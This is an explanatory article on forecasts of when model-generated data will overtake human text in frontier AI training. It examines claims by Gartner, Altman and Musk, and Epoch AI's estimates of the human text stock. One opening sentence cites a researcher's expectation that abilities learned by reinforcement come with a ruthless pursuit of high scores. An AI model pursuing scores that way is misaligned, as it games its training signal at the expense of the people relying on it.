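# Forecasts of when model-generated data will dominate frontier AI training

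## What it would mean for model-generated data to dominate training

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, get most of their abilities from text. For years, people wrote nearly all of that text, as web pages, books, encyclopedia articles and computer code. Developers now also train on model-generated data, meaning text or records of actions that an AI model produced. Since 2021, industry analysts, AI executives and researchers have forecast when this data will overtake human writing in the training of the strongest ("frontier") models. Some forecast the year directly, while others forecast when developers will run out of human text, which seems to imply that model-generated data will then overtake it.

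People watch the model-generated share of training data as a sign of whether models still learn mainly by imitating people. This matters especially to safety researchers. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject the main arguments that a system trained to imitate humans would threaten human survival. Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, expects abilities learned by trial and error to come with a ruthless pursuit of high scores.

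### How a model learns from text

Developers measure text in tokens, each of which is a common word or a piece of a longer one. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a study from the research group Epoch AI, gives an average of about 0.8 words per token in English. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words. A token count can mean either the size of the dataset or the number of tokens the model processes in training, which can be much larger because developers may run through the same data more than once.

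In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token. The training program compares that prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token slightly more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this process runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model", which can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user asks.

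Everything after that is post-training. Part of it is the same prediction training on a smaller scale, using worked examples such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more probable. The score can come from people who compare answers or from a verifier, a procedure that checks the output, such as a unit test for code, a proof checker or a comparison with the known answer to a maths problem. With a verifier, nobody has to write a good solution, and the model learns from text it generated itself.

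The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that progress from 2018 to 2023 came mainly from larger pretraining runs, and that OpenAI scaled its own up by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Reinforcement learning was a small addition until developers began applying large amounts of it to pretrained models. A count of pretraining tokens alone therefore now leaves out much of what goes into a frontier model.

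The boundary between pretraining and post-training is also unclear. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) mentions a "mid-training" stage at Meta that trains the model on synthetic reasoning data after the main pretraining run and before reinforcement learning. Counting that data as pretraining rather than post-training raises the generated share of pretraining data, even though the model is the same.

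### Four kinds of model-generated data

Analysts often write about "synthetic data", a broader category that also includes simulations and anonymised business records. Four kinds of model-generated data matter most for language models.

In rephrasing, a developer asks a model to rewrite a human document, such as a web page, and adds the new version to the training set. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi et al., 2026) describes FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens built with prompts such as "Rewrite the document as a comprehensive FAQ" and others that ask for a tutorial, a table, or a mathematical word problem with a worked solution. Nvidia's researchers had earlier rephrased two trillion tokens for the Nemotron-CC dataset.

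There is no obvious point at which a model stops editing human text and becomes its author. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes rephrasing as keeping the source's meaning while polishing the surface, for instance by removing leftovers from web scraping. By that description, the model only edits. But two of the prompts that Niklaus and colleagues tested go further. The word-problem prompt asks for a problem and a solution that the web page never contained, and "Continue" has the model write on from where the document stops. Kang and colleagues avoid the problem by defining "synthetic data" as any text that existing models or automated pipelines generate, including rephrased pages.

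A model can write training text from a prompt alone, without a source document. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI, 2025) calls this the "generator-driven" approach, since the knowledge in the text has to come from the model. An early example was TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by OpenAI's GPT-4 that was good enough to train small models from scratch. Cosmopedia, a later and much larger set, holds over 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories. This approach can still draw on human writing. Kang and colleagues took random keywords from a web crawl and had a model write textbook chapters of about 450 tokens each on the topics those keywords suggested.

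A developer can also train a model on answers from a stronger one, a practice known as distillation. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, fine-tuned smaller models on reasoning written by its R1 model. Bengio and colleagues note that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with only 1,000 examples from a leading model. Distillation can therefore change a model a great deal while barely changing the share of its training data that is model-generated.

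Training on model-generated data is hard to classify as imitation or reinforcement learning. Suppose company A trains a model by reinforcement learning, the model's reasoning ends up on the internet, and company B trains its own model to imitate that reasoning. Byrnes, who is interested in where a model's abilities come from, would count B's training as reinforcement learning.

The last kind is the rollout, a model's attempt at a task during reinforcement learning, including all its written reasoning and actions. Rollouts accumulate quickly because computers can produce and check them continuously. According to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working against a proof checker. That is about a thousand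 generated proofs for every human one. But AlphaProof is a specialised system and a proof checker is a nearly ideal verifier, so the ratio is weak evidence about general-purpose models.

Some model-generated text also enters training sets unintentionally. People post AI output that looks like human text on the web, and crawlers collect it. A developer who counts a whole web crawl as human-written will understate the generated share by an unknown amount.

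### One model, several shares

In a hypothetical case, a developer pretrains a model on 30 trillion tokens. People wrote 21 trillion of them, 7 trillion are rephrased human documents, and a model wrote the other 2 trillion from prompts. Reinforcement learning then adds 5 trillion tokens of rollouts. These figures omit the worked examples, which are few by comparison. How much of the training is model-generated?

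| | Pretraining only | All stages |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased text counts as generated | 9 of 30 trillion: 30% | 14 of 35 trillion: 40% |
| Rephrased text counts as human | 2 of 30 trillion: 7% | 7 of 35 trillion: 20% |

All four figures are correct, so one commentator could call the model 93% human and another could call it 40% artificial without disagreeing about the facts.

None of the four reaches one half, the point known as the crossover. But if the 21 trillion human tokens are 10.5 trillion distinct tokens that the model sees twice, and it sees each generated token only once, then counting distinct tokens instead of tokens seen raises the generated share to 46% of pretraining and 57% of all stages. The 57% figure is past the crossover, though only the counting method has changed and not the training.

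The forecast date also depends on what is counted. Using the original count of tokens seen, if rollouts double every year while the rest of the recipe stays fixed, the model-generated share across all stages passes one half in about 15 months, when rollouts exceed 12 trillion tokens. If rephrased text counts as human, rollouts have to exceed 26 trillion, which takes nearly two and a half years. The share in pretraining alone never passes one half, because that count excludes rollouts and everything else stays fixed.

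One could also measure dominance by computation instead of tokens. Byrnes passes on a guess that reinforcement learning with verifiers takes 20% of the computation in training, and allows that the true figure might be over half. Another measure is how much the model learns from each source, which is closer to what people want to know but much harder to measure. In pretraining the model gets a correction on every token, while in reinforcement learning a long attempt may yield only a pass or a fail. Byrnes reckons that even with half of the computation, reinforcement learning might supply only 0.01% of the information that training puts into the model.

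Byrnes illustrates the gap with made-up numbers. In his example, random output would solve a task with a probability of about one in 10<sup>100</sup>. Imitation raises the probability to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning raises it from there to 90%. Imitation therefore doubles the probability about 322 times, and reinforcement learning about 10 times. Byrnes acknowledges that a tool that works 90% of the time is worth vastly more than one that works 0.1% of the time. A commenter on the post similarly objects that a small change to how a model reasons may matter far more than any number of trivial facts, such as which pastry a bakery is known for.

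The share of generated tokens therefore does not prove whether human or generated text contributed more to what a model learned. Token counts are easy for a developer to add up, but few developers of leading models publish enough for outsiders to do the same.

### What a forecast must fix

A forecast that model-generated data will "dominate" cannot come out right or wrong until it fixes five things.

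1. The kind of data. In the invented example, moving rephrased text from one column to the other halves the share across all stages and cuts the pretraining share by more than three quarters.
2. The training stage. "Most of pretraining" and "most of training" are different claims, and rollouts count towards only one of them.
3. The set of models. "Frontier" might mean the single strongest model or everything that a handful of companies release in a year. The choice matters because, as Kang and colleagues remark, developers have leaned on generated text more for small models than for the largest ones.
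4. The threshold. One half is the natural choice, but forecasters do not always make it. Silver and Sutton expect experience, meaning data from an agent's own interactions, to "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data used in today's systems". A share of 51% would hardly count as dwarfing. Their comparison is also with the human data of 2025, so it could come true even if human data kept growing and stayed ahead.
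5. The date. "Soon" will not do, and a forecast should also say whether the clock stops when a model is trained or when it is released, which can be months apart.

One testable forecast is that by the end of 2028, model-generated tokens, including rephrased text, will make up more than half of the pretraining tokens for each of the three highest-scoring models on a named index. This may well be wrong, but people could check it if developers disclosed enough about their pretraining data.

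Forecasts about the supply of human text can also be scored, but they predict a different event. The exhaustion date is the year in which a single training run would use the whole effective stock of public human text. That stock excludes low-quality text and allows for useful repetition. In a revision using data up to 2024, Villalobos and colleagues put the stock at around 400 trillion tokens and the median exhaustion date at 2028.

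That calculation does not require a crossover in 2028. A model trained on the entire stock and nothing else would have a generated share of zero, and raising that share to one half would take another 400 trillion tokens of generated text. Developers could also turn to private data, to images and scientific databases, or to methods that let models learn more from each token, all of which Villalobos and colleagues discuss alongside generated text.

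The crossover could just as well come before human text runs out. The developer in the invented example uses 21 trillion human tokens, about a twentieth of the estimated stock of public text. If it found that its models learned more from rephrased pages than from raw ones, it could replace raw pages with rephrased ones and pass the halfway mark with most of that stock still unused.

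## The view that generated data will take over within a few years

Many forecasters skip the question of how much human text is left and name a year. The most repeated years come from Gartner, an American research and consulting company, whose analysts have at various times given 2024, 2028 and 2030. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in 2023 that all data would "soon" be synthetic, and other executives have since said that human data is used up. Gartner and Altman were mostly talking about different kinds of data, though writers often cite these statements as if they supported one another.

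### Gartner's forecasts for 2024, 2028 and 2030

The forecast for 2024 dates from at least 24 July 2021, when it appeared on Andrew White's Gartner blog. *Are You Still Using Real Data to Train Your AI?* (Strickland, 2022) links to that post. In March 2022, INFORMS (2022), a society for operations research, published the fuller wording, which said synthetic data would make up 60% of the data used for "the development of AI and analytics projects" by 2024. In an August 2023 press release, Gartner (2023) shortened this to 60% of "data for AI", "up from 1% in 2021". Gartner reasoned that generative AI could now produce data that was hard to obtain from the real world.

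This implies that the ratio of synthetic to real data would rise about 150-fold in three years, or more than fivefold each year. At 1%, there is one unit of synthetic data for every 99 units of real data, and at 60% there are three for every two. Market researchers expected much slower growth. According to Tech Brew's *A primer on synthetic data, which is gaining steam for AI* (2022), the analytics firm Cognilytica valued the synthetic data market at $110 million in 2021 and forecast $1.15 billion in 2027, or growth of about 48% a year. The gap is wide, though sales are only a rough guide to volume, since many companies make their own data and prices can fall.

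Gartner estimated in *Is Synthetic Data the Future of AI?* (2022), a June interview with the analyst Alexander Linden, that synthetic data would "completely overshadow real data in AI models" by 2030, but it gave no percentage. That September, a Gartner analyst wrote more mildly in AI Business' *Can synthetic data drive the future of AI?* (2022) that synthetic data would overshadow real data "in a wide range of AI models". The milder forecast could come true even if the largest language models still learned mainly from human text.

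Grant Gross reported Gartner's forecast for 2028 in the magazine CIO in February 2025. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI and cryptocurrency technology might combine, lists the article with its summary line. In that line, Gartner projects that "80% of data used by AIs will be synthetic" by 2028, up from 20% in 2024. For that to happen, the ratio of synthetic to real data would have to double every year for four years. The 2024 baseline is only a third of the 60% that Gartner had forecast for that year, so either the earlier forecast was far too high or the two numbers measure different things.

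### What Gartner was counting

Linden defined synthetic data as data that is "artificially generated", in contrast to real data, "which is directly observed from the real world". This definition covers far more than the output of AI models. Gartner's examples in 2022 were banks simulating markets with many artificial agents to improve lending decisions or fight fraud, and retailers building cashierless checkout systems. Companies could also use artificial records for product demonstrations, hackathons and tests of new software, none of which requires training a model. Language-model pretraining does not come up, and ChatGPT was not released until five months later.

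The business press of the time described the same kinds of synthetic data. Vanian (2021), in *Why synthetic data is such a hot topic*, reported that the farm machinery maker John Deere trained its tractors to recognise weeds using artificial photographs of the same plant in sun, cloud and rain. An X-ray company with images of perhaps five different knives could generate many more variations to train airport scanners. A European telecommunications company could not use years of customer data because many of the customers had never consented, so it made an artificial copy with similar patterns and trained a model on the copy to predict who would cancel their service.

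In projects like these, synthetic data can easily make up nearly all of the training set. *Deep Aramaic* (Aioanei, Hunziker-Rodewald and colleagues, 2023) describes a model built to read damaged inscriptions in Old Aramaic, for which very few labelled photographs exist. The team generated 250,000 training images of the alphabet's 22 letters, with simulated stone, lighting and erosion, and the resulting model classified real letters on an eighth-century BCE statue with 95% accuracy. The project went far past the crossover, but its images came from a graphics pipeline rather than a language model, and we can learn little from its success about what data a frontier developer should use to train the next Claude or Gemini.

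The result also depends on how such projects are added up, which Gartner has not explained publicly. If every project counts equally, the Aramaic letters count as much as a frontier model's entire training set. If projects are measured in bytes, pictures and video far outweigh text. The text used to train Llama 3 takes up roughly 70 terabytes, as much as 70 million one-megabyte photographs. A few companies that simulate city traffic for self-driving cars could then push synthetic data past half of the global total without any change in how language models are trained.

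Gartner's reasons in 2022 also had little to do with quality. Linden said that real data is "almost always the best source of insights", but that it is often "expensive, imbalanced, unavailable or unusable due to privacy regulations". Linden also warned that synthetic data can mislead, that its quality depends on the model that made it, and that companies should check their results against human-labeled real data. In December 2021, five months after the 60% forecast appeared on the blog, Gartner's Sumit Agarwal told Vanian that startups selling synthetic data needed several more years to improve their technology and show that it worked outside a few test cases.

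Gartner's later publications on synthetic data mostly kept to the same business setting. Gartner's *Safeguarding Privacy with Synthetic Data* (2024) presents synthetic data as a way to train models on information that privacy rules would otherwise prevent them from using. In June 2025, Gartner (2025) called training on synthetic data "a critical strategy for enhancing privacy and generating diverse datasets".

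In January 2026 the company made a different claim, this time about language models. Gartner (2026) pointed out that some of the websites, books and code repositories that developers train on already contain AI-generated material, and predicted that nearly all such sources eventually will if current trends continue. This prediction concerns text that gets into training sets by accident, and it could come true even if the generated share were small. If a model wrote one page in twenty on every website, every website would contain generated text, but the generated share would be only 5%.

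### How the forecasts became claims about all AI training

Journalists soon dropped the forecast's qualifications. In April 2022 Tech Brew reported that 60% of "all AI training data" might be synthetic by 2024, in an article mainly about tables of business records. Later that month Strickland wrote that Gartner expected 60% of the data "used to train AI systems" to be synthetic, but left out the year. VentureBeat's *Why synthetic data makes real AI better* later called the forecast "oft-quoted" and added the one for 2030 directly after it. Gartner also broadened the claim itself, leaving out the mention of analytics projects in its August 2023 release.

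Researchers then cited Gartner's forecasts to show that their methods had a future. Aioanei and colleagues repeated both forecasts and drew a growth curve from them, so the curve shows Gartner's expectations, not measured data. *Insights from Publishing Open Data in Industry-Academia Collaboration* (2025) describes "a shift towards using synthetic data for AI", from 1% in 2021 to 60% in 2024, as if the shift had been measured. *Synthetic Data in Healthcare* (2023) includes an estimate that a majority of the data used to train models will be synthetic "as soon as 2030". That is a much weaker claim than complete overshadowing, since a majority could be 51%.

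Some versions of this view are wrong. Dataversity's *When Real Data Runs Dry* attributes to Gartner a forecast that 75% of the data in AI projects will be synthetic by 2026. This probably comes from a forecast cited in IBM's *Synthetic data generation*, that 75% of businesses will use generative AI to create synthetic customer data by 2026. A business that creates one synthetic customer list would count towards that figure, whatever else it trains on. In September 2025, AI Magazine (2025) still used the present tense, "predicts", for a Gartner forecast about 2024.

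The forecasts were applied to language models last. *The Synthetic Mirror* (2025) cites a Gartner prediction that synthetic data will dominate by 2030, then attributes the rise of synthetic data to a shortage of material for training large language models. Allen and colleagues similarly explain that developers are approaching the limits of public web text, then give estimates that "80% of training data will be synthetic by 2028". They cite two sources for this figure. CIO's summary line refers to "data used by AIs", which could include records that a finished system reads while it works. The other source is a news article about Elon Musk, whose remarks concerned the exhaustion of human data.

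This repetition adds no evidence. Someone who has seen 60%, 75% and 80% in a dozen places may think there is a consensus, but most of those places trace back to one company. A forecast about bank records and weed photographs could also prove right about language models, but applying it to them would require separate reasons.

### Altman's statements from 2023 to 2026

Altman was talking about language models when he said at an event in May 2023 that he was "pretty confident that soon all data will be synthetic data". Al-Sibai, who took the line from the Financial Times, calls it a quip in *AI Developers Are Already Quietly Training AI Models Using AI-Generated Data*. It should probably be read as one, because the literal claim would be false if a training set included even one old web crawl.

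Altman made a more careful remark the same year at the Sohn investment conference. Fortune later reported that he accepted OpenAI would run out of content for its models, but thought this would be all right once developers got past a "synthetic data event horizon", the point at which a model is good enough to create good training data. Past that point, each model can help supply training data for the next, whereas text generated by earlier models is worse than what people write and dilutes the training set. This is a mechanism by which generated data could take over, but Altman did not say when it would happen or how to recognise the threshold.

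In late May 2024, Altman sounded more doubtful in an interview at the AI for Good summit in Geneva, suggesting that it would be strange if the best way to train a model were to generate a quadrillion tokens and feed them back in. A quadrillion is 1,000 trillion, about 67 times the size of Llama 3's training set. His doubt seems to be about the quantity of generated text, not its use, because a model that needed that much of its own output to improve would be learning inefficiently. Even so, the remark is hard to reconcile with his "all data" comment a year earlier. A developer whose models learned more from each token might need far less generated text, so the human-written share of its training data could stay high.

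By April 2026, Altman was again confident about synthetic data. MediaPost's *Sam Altman's Warning* discusses an interview in which the journalist Nicholas Thompson asked him whether models could be trained on it. Altman answered, "I believe you could get there entirely on synthetic data." Thompson then asked whether such a model could outperform one that had learned from human content. Altman described a thought experiment in which a model with "no human data" eventually surpasses human knowledge of mathematics, and he thought the answer would be yes.

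Mathematics is an especially favorable case because a proof checker can verify the model's work. There is no similar check for a biography or legal advice, and even AlphaProof started from human proofs. Even if OpenAI could train a model without human text, it might never do so, since human text is available and works. MediaPost nevertheless concludes from the interview that AI is already losing its connection to shared human experience, a much bigger claim than Altman made.

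The statements are easy to reconcile if the 2023 quip is taken lightly. On that reading, Altman has always thought that generated data can replace human data once it is good enough, and doubts only that producing enormous amounts of it is the best approach. But then his statements barely amount to a forecast. Altman also runs a company whose investors would be unhappy to hear that a shortage of text was about to stop its progress.

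### The claim that human data has already run out

Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, said in a January 2025 interview reported by Fortune that "the cumulative sum of human knowledge has been exhausted in AI training", and that this had happened "basically last year". He said developers now have to use data that models make. He compared the process to a model writing an essay and then grading it, and expected it to make models more likely to state falsehoods with confidence.

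Neema Raphael, the chief data officer of the bank Goldman Sachs, said on a podcast in October 2025 that "we've already run out of data." *AI and Data Exhaustion* (Murrell, 2025) quotes the remark from The Independent, along with Raphael's worry about a "creative plateau" if all the data becomes synthetic. It also reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had announced "peak data" the year before and compared human writing to a fossil fuel.

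Raphael works at a bank that uses AI, and has less direct knowledge of frontier training sets than Musk or Sutskever. None of the three gave a token count, and researchers who have counted put the exhaustion date later. "Run out" could also mean that a developer has collected all the text that is easy to get, all the text worth having, or all the text that exists. Developers could well have collected all the easily available text by 2024, but they certainly had not collected everything, if only because people kept writing.

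Even if Musk is right, the crossover does not follow immediately. If a developer stops finding new human text, keeps what it has, and fills all further growth with generated text, the generated share reaches one half when the training set has doubled. That takes about 20 months if the set grows by 50% a year, and more than seven years if it grows by 10%. If the developer repeats its human text instead of generating more, generated text may never make up half of the training tokens, counting repeats.

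### The best case for an early takeover

These forecasts could still be right despite their weak support. A decent argument for them starts from what a developer faces each time it assembles a new training set, and it does not depend on Gartner's numbers or Altman's outlook.

New human text is getting harder to find and use, so the usable supply can shrink even while people write more than ever. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere, told the Financial Times in 2023 that human-created data is "extremely expensive", and that the web is too "noisy and messy" to represent the data a developer wants. Website owners are also restricting access. Fortune cites a study of 14,000 web domains by the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group led from MIT, which found growing restrictions on the sources behind AI training sets, in some cases affecting 45% of the material.

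Much of the remaining data is private. Companies and hospitals hold records that would be useful for training, but they cannot share them without breaking the law or the trust of the people concerned. Artificial records that keep the patterns but leave out the real individuals avoid part of that problem, which is why banks and insurers were among the first to try them. Copyright is another reason to generate data. Developers have signed deals with publishers, and OpenAI reportedly had employees transcribe podcasts and YouTube videos, possibly in breach of copyright law. Developers don't have to pay a publisher for a textbook chapter that a model writes. However, the model may have learned to write it from published books, which leaves open the legal question of using those books for training.

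Control over content may be the most important reason in the long run. Linden called real data "happenstance". John Deere could wait years for a photograph of one particular weed in the rain, or it could generate one the same afternoon. Similarly, a language-model developer will not find ten thousand worked problems on the web that all cover one topic, at one level of difficulty, with every step written out, but a model can write them. The developer can also generate more examples of whatever its last model did badly, which it cannot do by crawling human writing.

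These reasons reinforce each other. Human text costs more when publishers restrict access or courts award damages, while generated data gets better as models improve. It is hard to think of a comparable trend that would push developers back towards human writing, except a failure of generated data itself. Adoption already looks broad. *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025) lists OpenAI, Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta and IBM among the companies that have reported using synthetic data in development or advertised their models' ability to make it. In 2023, Gomez hoped for models that "ask their own questions, discover new truths and create their own knowledge". If that works, developers will need human text only to get models started.

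The argument is persuasive about the direction of change but gives almost no basis for predicting the year. Scarcity, privacy and copyright mainly affect the acquisition of new documents, and developers can reuse the trillions of tokens they already hold in every new model. For the generated share to pass one half, developers have to add generated text faster than they reuse old human text, or discard some of the old text. Broad adoption does not show how large the share is either, since a company that generates 2% of its training tokens counts as an adopter just as one that generates 70% does. According to the same 2025 study, developers also use models to create benchmarks, which are tests rather than training data.

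Privacy is also a weaker reason to use generated data than it seems, because companies can anonymise their real data instead. Bonnie Titone, the chief information officer of Duke Energy, said at a Fortune event in 2021 that the company's experiments with synthetic data had produced AI systems that were not very good, and that it preferred to disguise its real data. Her remarks are five years old and concerned business records, but a hospital that can anonymise its patient files well also has less need for synthetic ones.

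### Which of these forecasts anyone could score

None of the statements above fixes all five things that a testable forecast needs.

| Forecast | Kind of data | Training stage | Models | Threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of data for AI | Anything artificial | None | All AI | 60% | 2024 |
| 80% of data used by AIs | "Synthetic" | None | All AI | 80% | 2028 |
| "Completely overshadow" | Anything artificial | None | All AI | None | 2030 |
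| "Soon all data" | "Synthetic" | None | None | 100% | None |
| "Entirely on synthetic data" | "Synthetic" | All, by implication | At least one | 100% | None |

The two Gartner percentages come closest to a testable forecast, because they give a number and a year. But nobody outside the company can check them as they stand, because the public statements give no unit and describe no method, such as a survey, a sample of projects or a formula. A method may exist in Gartner's private research, and in 2022 the company referred its clients to a separate report on when and how to use synthetic data. Outsiders can still read the 60% and the 80% as other writers have, as shares of the tokens that frontier language models train on, and compare them with what developers disclose. That would test the popular claim fairly but would be slightly unfair to Gartner, which didn't publicly specify that unit.

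The forecast for 2030 needs a threshold before it can be tested. "Completely overshadow" suggests a generated share of something like 90%, but a defender could later settle for 60%. Altman's 2023 remark cannot be proved wrong because "soon" sets no deadline. A single strong model that had learned without any human data would prove his 2026 remark, but failed attempts could not disprove it, since someone might still succeed. Musk and Raphael made claims about the past, which can be compared with estimates of how much human text exists, but that comparison would not show what share of training data is generated.

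Better disclosure would help with all of these. A November 2024 draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, recommended that developers document how they generate training data and name the models they used. Outsiders would then know how a developer made its generated data, but they would still need a token count to work out what share of the training data it makes up.

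## The view that the supply of human text sets the date

Some forecasters start from the amount of text people have already written and estimate when developers will have used it up. Villalobos and colleagues published the most detailed of these calculations, which gives a median exhaustion date of 2028. To predict the crossover from that date, forecasters must also assume that developers will generate whatever text they can no longer collect, an assumption much shakier than the calculation itself.

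### Counting the text on the public web

Nobody has a complete list of web pages, so Villalobos and colleagues use Google's search index as a stand-in. They estimate that it contains 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. For the length of a page they turn to Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's public archive of the web, where the average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text once the layout code is gone. A token takes up about four bytes. So:

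250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes per page × 0.25 tokens per byte ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The paper's own figure is higher, at 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. It comes from a simulation that repeatedly draws each input at random from its range. The ranges extend further toward a large web than toward a small one, which probably accounts for the extra 70 trillion.

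As a check, the team also estimated how much people write. From user statistics for the big platforms, they calculated that people put between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens online in 2024. Scaling that by the number of internet users in each year and adding up the years gives about 3,100 trillion tokens. This total is an upper bound because it includes closed platforms such as Facebook, which search engines mostly cannot reach. The figure of 510 trillion is well below it.

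The web also grows, but the evidence on how fast is contradictory. Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade, while internet traffic was growing by 24% a year in 2016. The paper's estimate is 0% to 10% a year. The exact rate hardly matters, because ten years of growth at 20% instead of 10% would make the web 2.4 times larger than it would otherwise be, and training sets have been growing by that factor every year.

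### From raw text to the effective stock

A lot of web text is spam, boilerplate or near-copies of other pages. Villalobos and colleagues consider one dataset better than another if the same amount of it trains a better model. They rely on an experiment by Marion and colleagues in which ordinary filters cut a web crawl to a fifth of its size, and the best model came from keeping only the better half of what remained. Other researchers got good results with filters that removed less text. Villalobos and colleagues therefore assume that between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text is worth training on.

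Repetition, by contrast, makes the supply of human text last longer. A model learns something from a second pass over the same text, though less than it would from new text. Muennighoff and colleagues estimated that repetition can make a dataset worth at most 3 to 15 times its actual size. Villalobos and colleagues cap the gain at five times, because reaching 15 would take far more passes than the one to four that developers usually make.

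A fifth of 510 trillion tokens is about 100 trillion, and a threefold gain from repetition raises that to about 300 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues published the same figure for the effective stock in June 2024, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. After both adjustments, the effective stock is about 60% of the raw one. A few years of growth in the web would bring the effective stock close to 400 trillion, the level at which the paper's supply and demand projections meet.

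### How fast training sets grow

To estimate demand, Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend to the training set sizes of about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. The sizes grew by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, which is a factor of 2.4 (95% interval: 1.9 to 3.0).

A second projection starts from computing power. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per token for each of the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. With N parameters and D tokens, the total computation C is therefore 6ND. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that a developer gets the best model for a given amount of computation by using about 20 tokens per parameter, which makes N equal to D/20. Substituting gives C = 6D²/20, and hence

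D = √(20C/6)

Because of the square root, a hundredfold increase in computation requires only ten times as much data. This projection follows the historical trend until about 2030 and then slows, since chips, electricity and money limit how much computation a developer can buy. The paper gives the two projections equal weight. The median exhaustion date is 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032, and the run that uses up the stock would take about 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations. For that much computation, the formula gives 408 trillion tokens, as expected.

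A simple calculation gives nearly the same date. Llama 3, released in April 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Reaching 400 trillion would take a 26.7-fold increase, and at 0.38 orders of magnitude per year that takes log₁₀(26.7)/0.38, or about 3.75 years, which is early 2028.

In the same calculation, a tenfold error in the stock moves the date by only 1/0.38, or 2.6 years. If the effective stock were 100 trillion tokens, exhaustion would come in mid-2026, and if it were 1,000 trillion, in early 2029. Keeping the stock at 400 trillion and varying the growth rate across its interval gives dates from 2027 to 2029. The forecast depends much more on whether training sets keep growing exponentially than on the size of the web.

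Overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more data, brings the date forward. A developer that expects heavy use of a model may do this because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Overtraining by a factor of five means using five times as many tokens per parameter, which takes √5, or 2.2, times as much data for the same computation and moves exhaustion to 2027. Overtraining by a factor of 100 takes ten times as much data and moves it to 2025. Villalobos and colleagues found, in a simplified model of developers' costs and revenues, that overtraining by as much as a factor of 100 might be profitable. But they consider five a reasonable figure for frontier models, since overtraining gets very expensive for the largest runs. Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 by a factor of ten, and only the 8-billion-parameter version by close to 100.

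### Why the date moved by four years

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) published the first version of the forecast in *Will we run out of ML data?*, predicting that developers would exhaust high-quality text "before 2026". That date reflected the late end of their uncertainty range, the end of 2025. Their median estimates were about the start of 2024 under one projection and the middle of 2024 under the other. They expected low-quality text to last until about 2032 or 2040, depending on the projection.

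At the time, the team thought of high-quality text narrowly, as a roughly even mix of scraped web pages and curated collections such as books and scientific papers. They estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of it. Villalobos and colleagues explain that two findings then changed the estimate. In 2023, Penedo and colleagues showed that carefully filtered web text can train better models than curated collections do. Because the web is far larger than those collections, this raised the estimate of high-quality text fivefold. The research on repetition raised it by a further factor of two to five.

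Together the changes raised the stock from about 10 trillion tokens to about 300 trillion. At the old growth rate, a thirtyfold increase delays the date by log₁₀(30)/0.38, or 3.9 years, which nearly matches the actual move from 2024 to 2028. Almost the whole revision therefore came from the larger estimate of supply. The amount of text in the world had barely changed in those two years, but researchers had learned to use more of it.

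Developers may still be learning how to filter text. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a study of models and datasets from 2019 to 2025, took a representative model recipe and a representative public dataset from each year and trained models on various combinations of them. It attributes most of the improvement over those years to the datasets. The largest of these runs used 10<sup>19</sup> operations, tens of millions of times fewer than a frontier run, so the result may not hold at full scale. If it does, an estimate of usable text based on 2023 filters is already out of date. Better filters can raise the estimate by recovering good passages from pages that older filters discarded, but they can also lower it by showing that most of a dataset once considered good contributes little to training.

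The old date is still repeated even though the estimate behind it has been superseded. 爱范儿's *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), a Chinese article on the shrinking supply of human writing, repeated in August that high-quality text might run out in 2026. It also gave the newer range of 2026 to 2032 for public text as a whole, as if both came from one forecast.

### Rival estimates of the stock

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues put the high-quality text on the public internet at approximately 10 trillion tokens and write that models already train on datasets approaching this limit. Their estimate is a thirtieth of Epoch AI's effective stock and smaller than Llama 3's training set in 2024.

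The two figures probably measure different things. Epoch AI's 2022 estimate of 10 trillion tokens used a strict standard of quality and counted every document once. Accepting the best tenth of the whole indexed web raises the estimate to about 50 trillion. Accepting the best fifth raises it to 100 trillion, and a threefold gain from repetition raises that to 300 trillion. Someone who thinks that filtered web pages are no substitute for books, or that repetition is a stopgap, can reasonably prefer an estimate near the low end. But that would mean the supply has already run out, and developers kept training larger models after it did.

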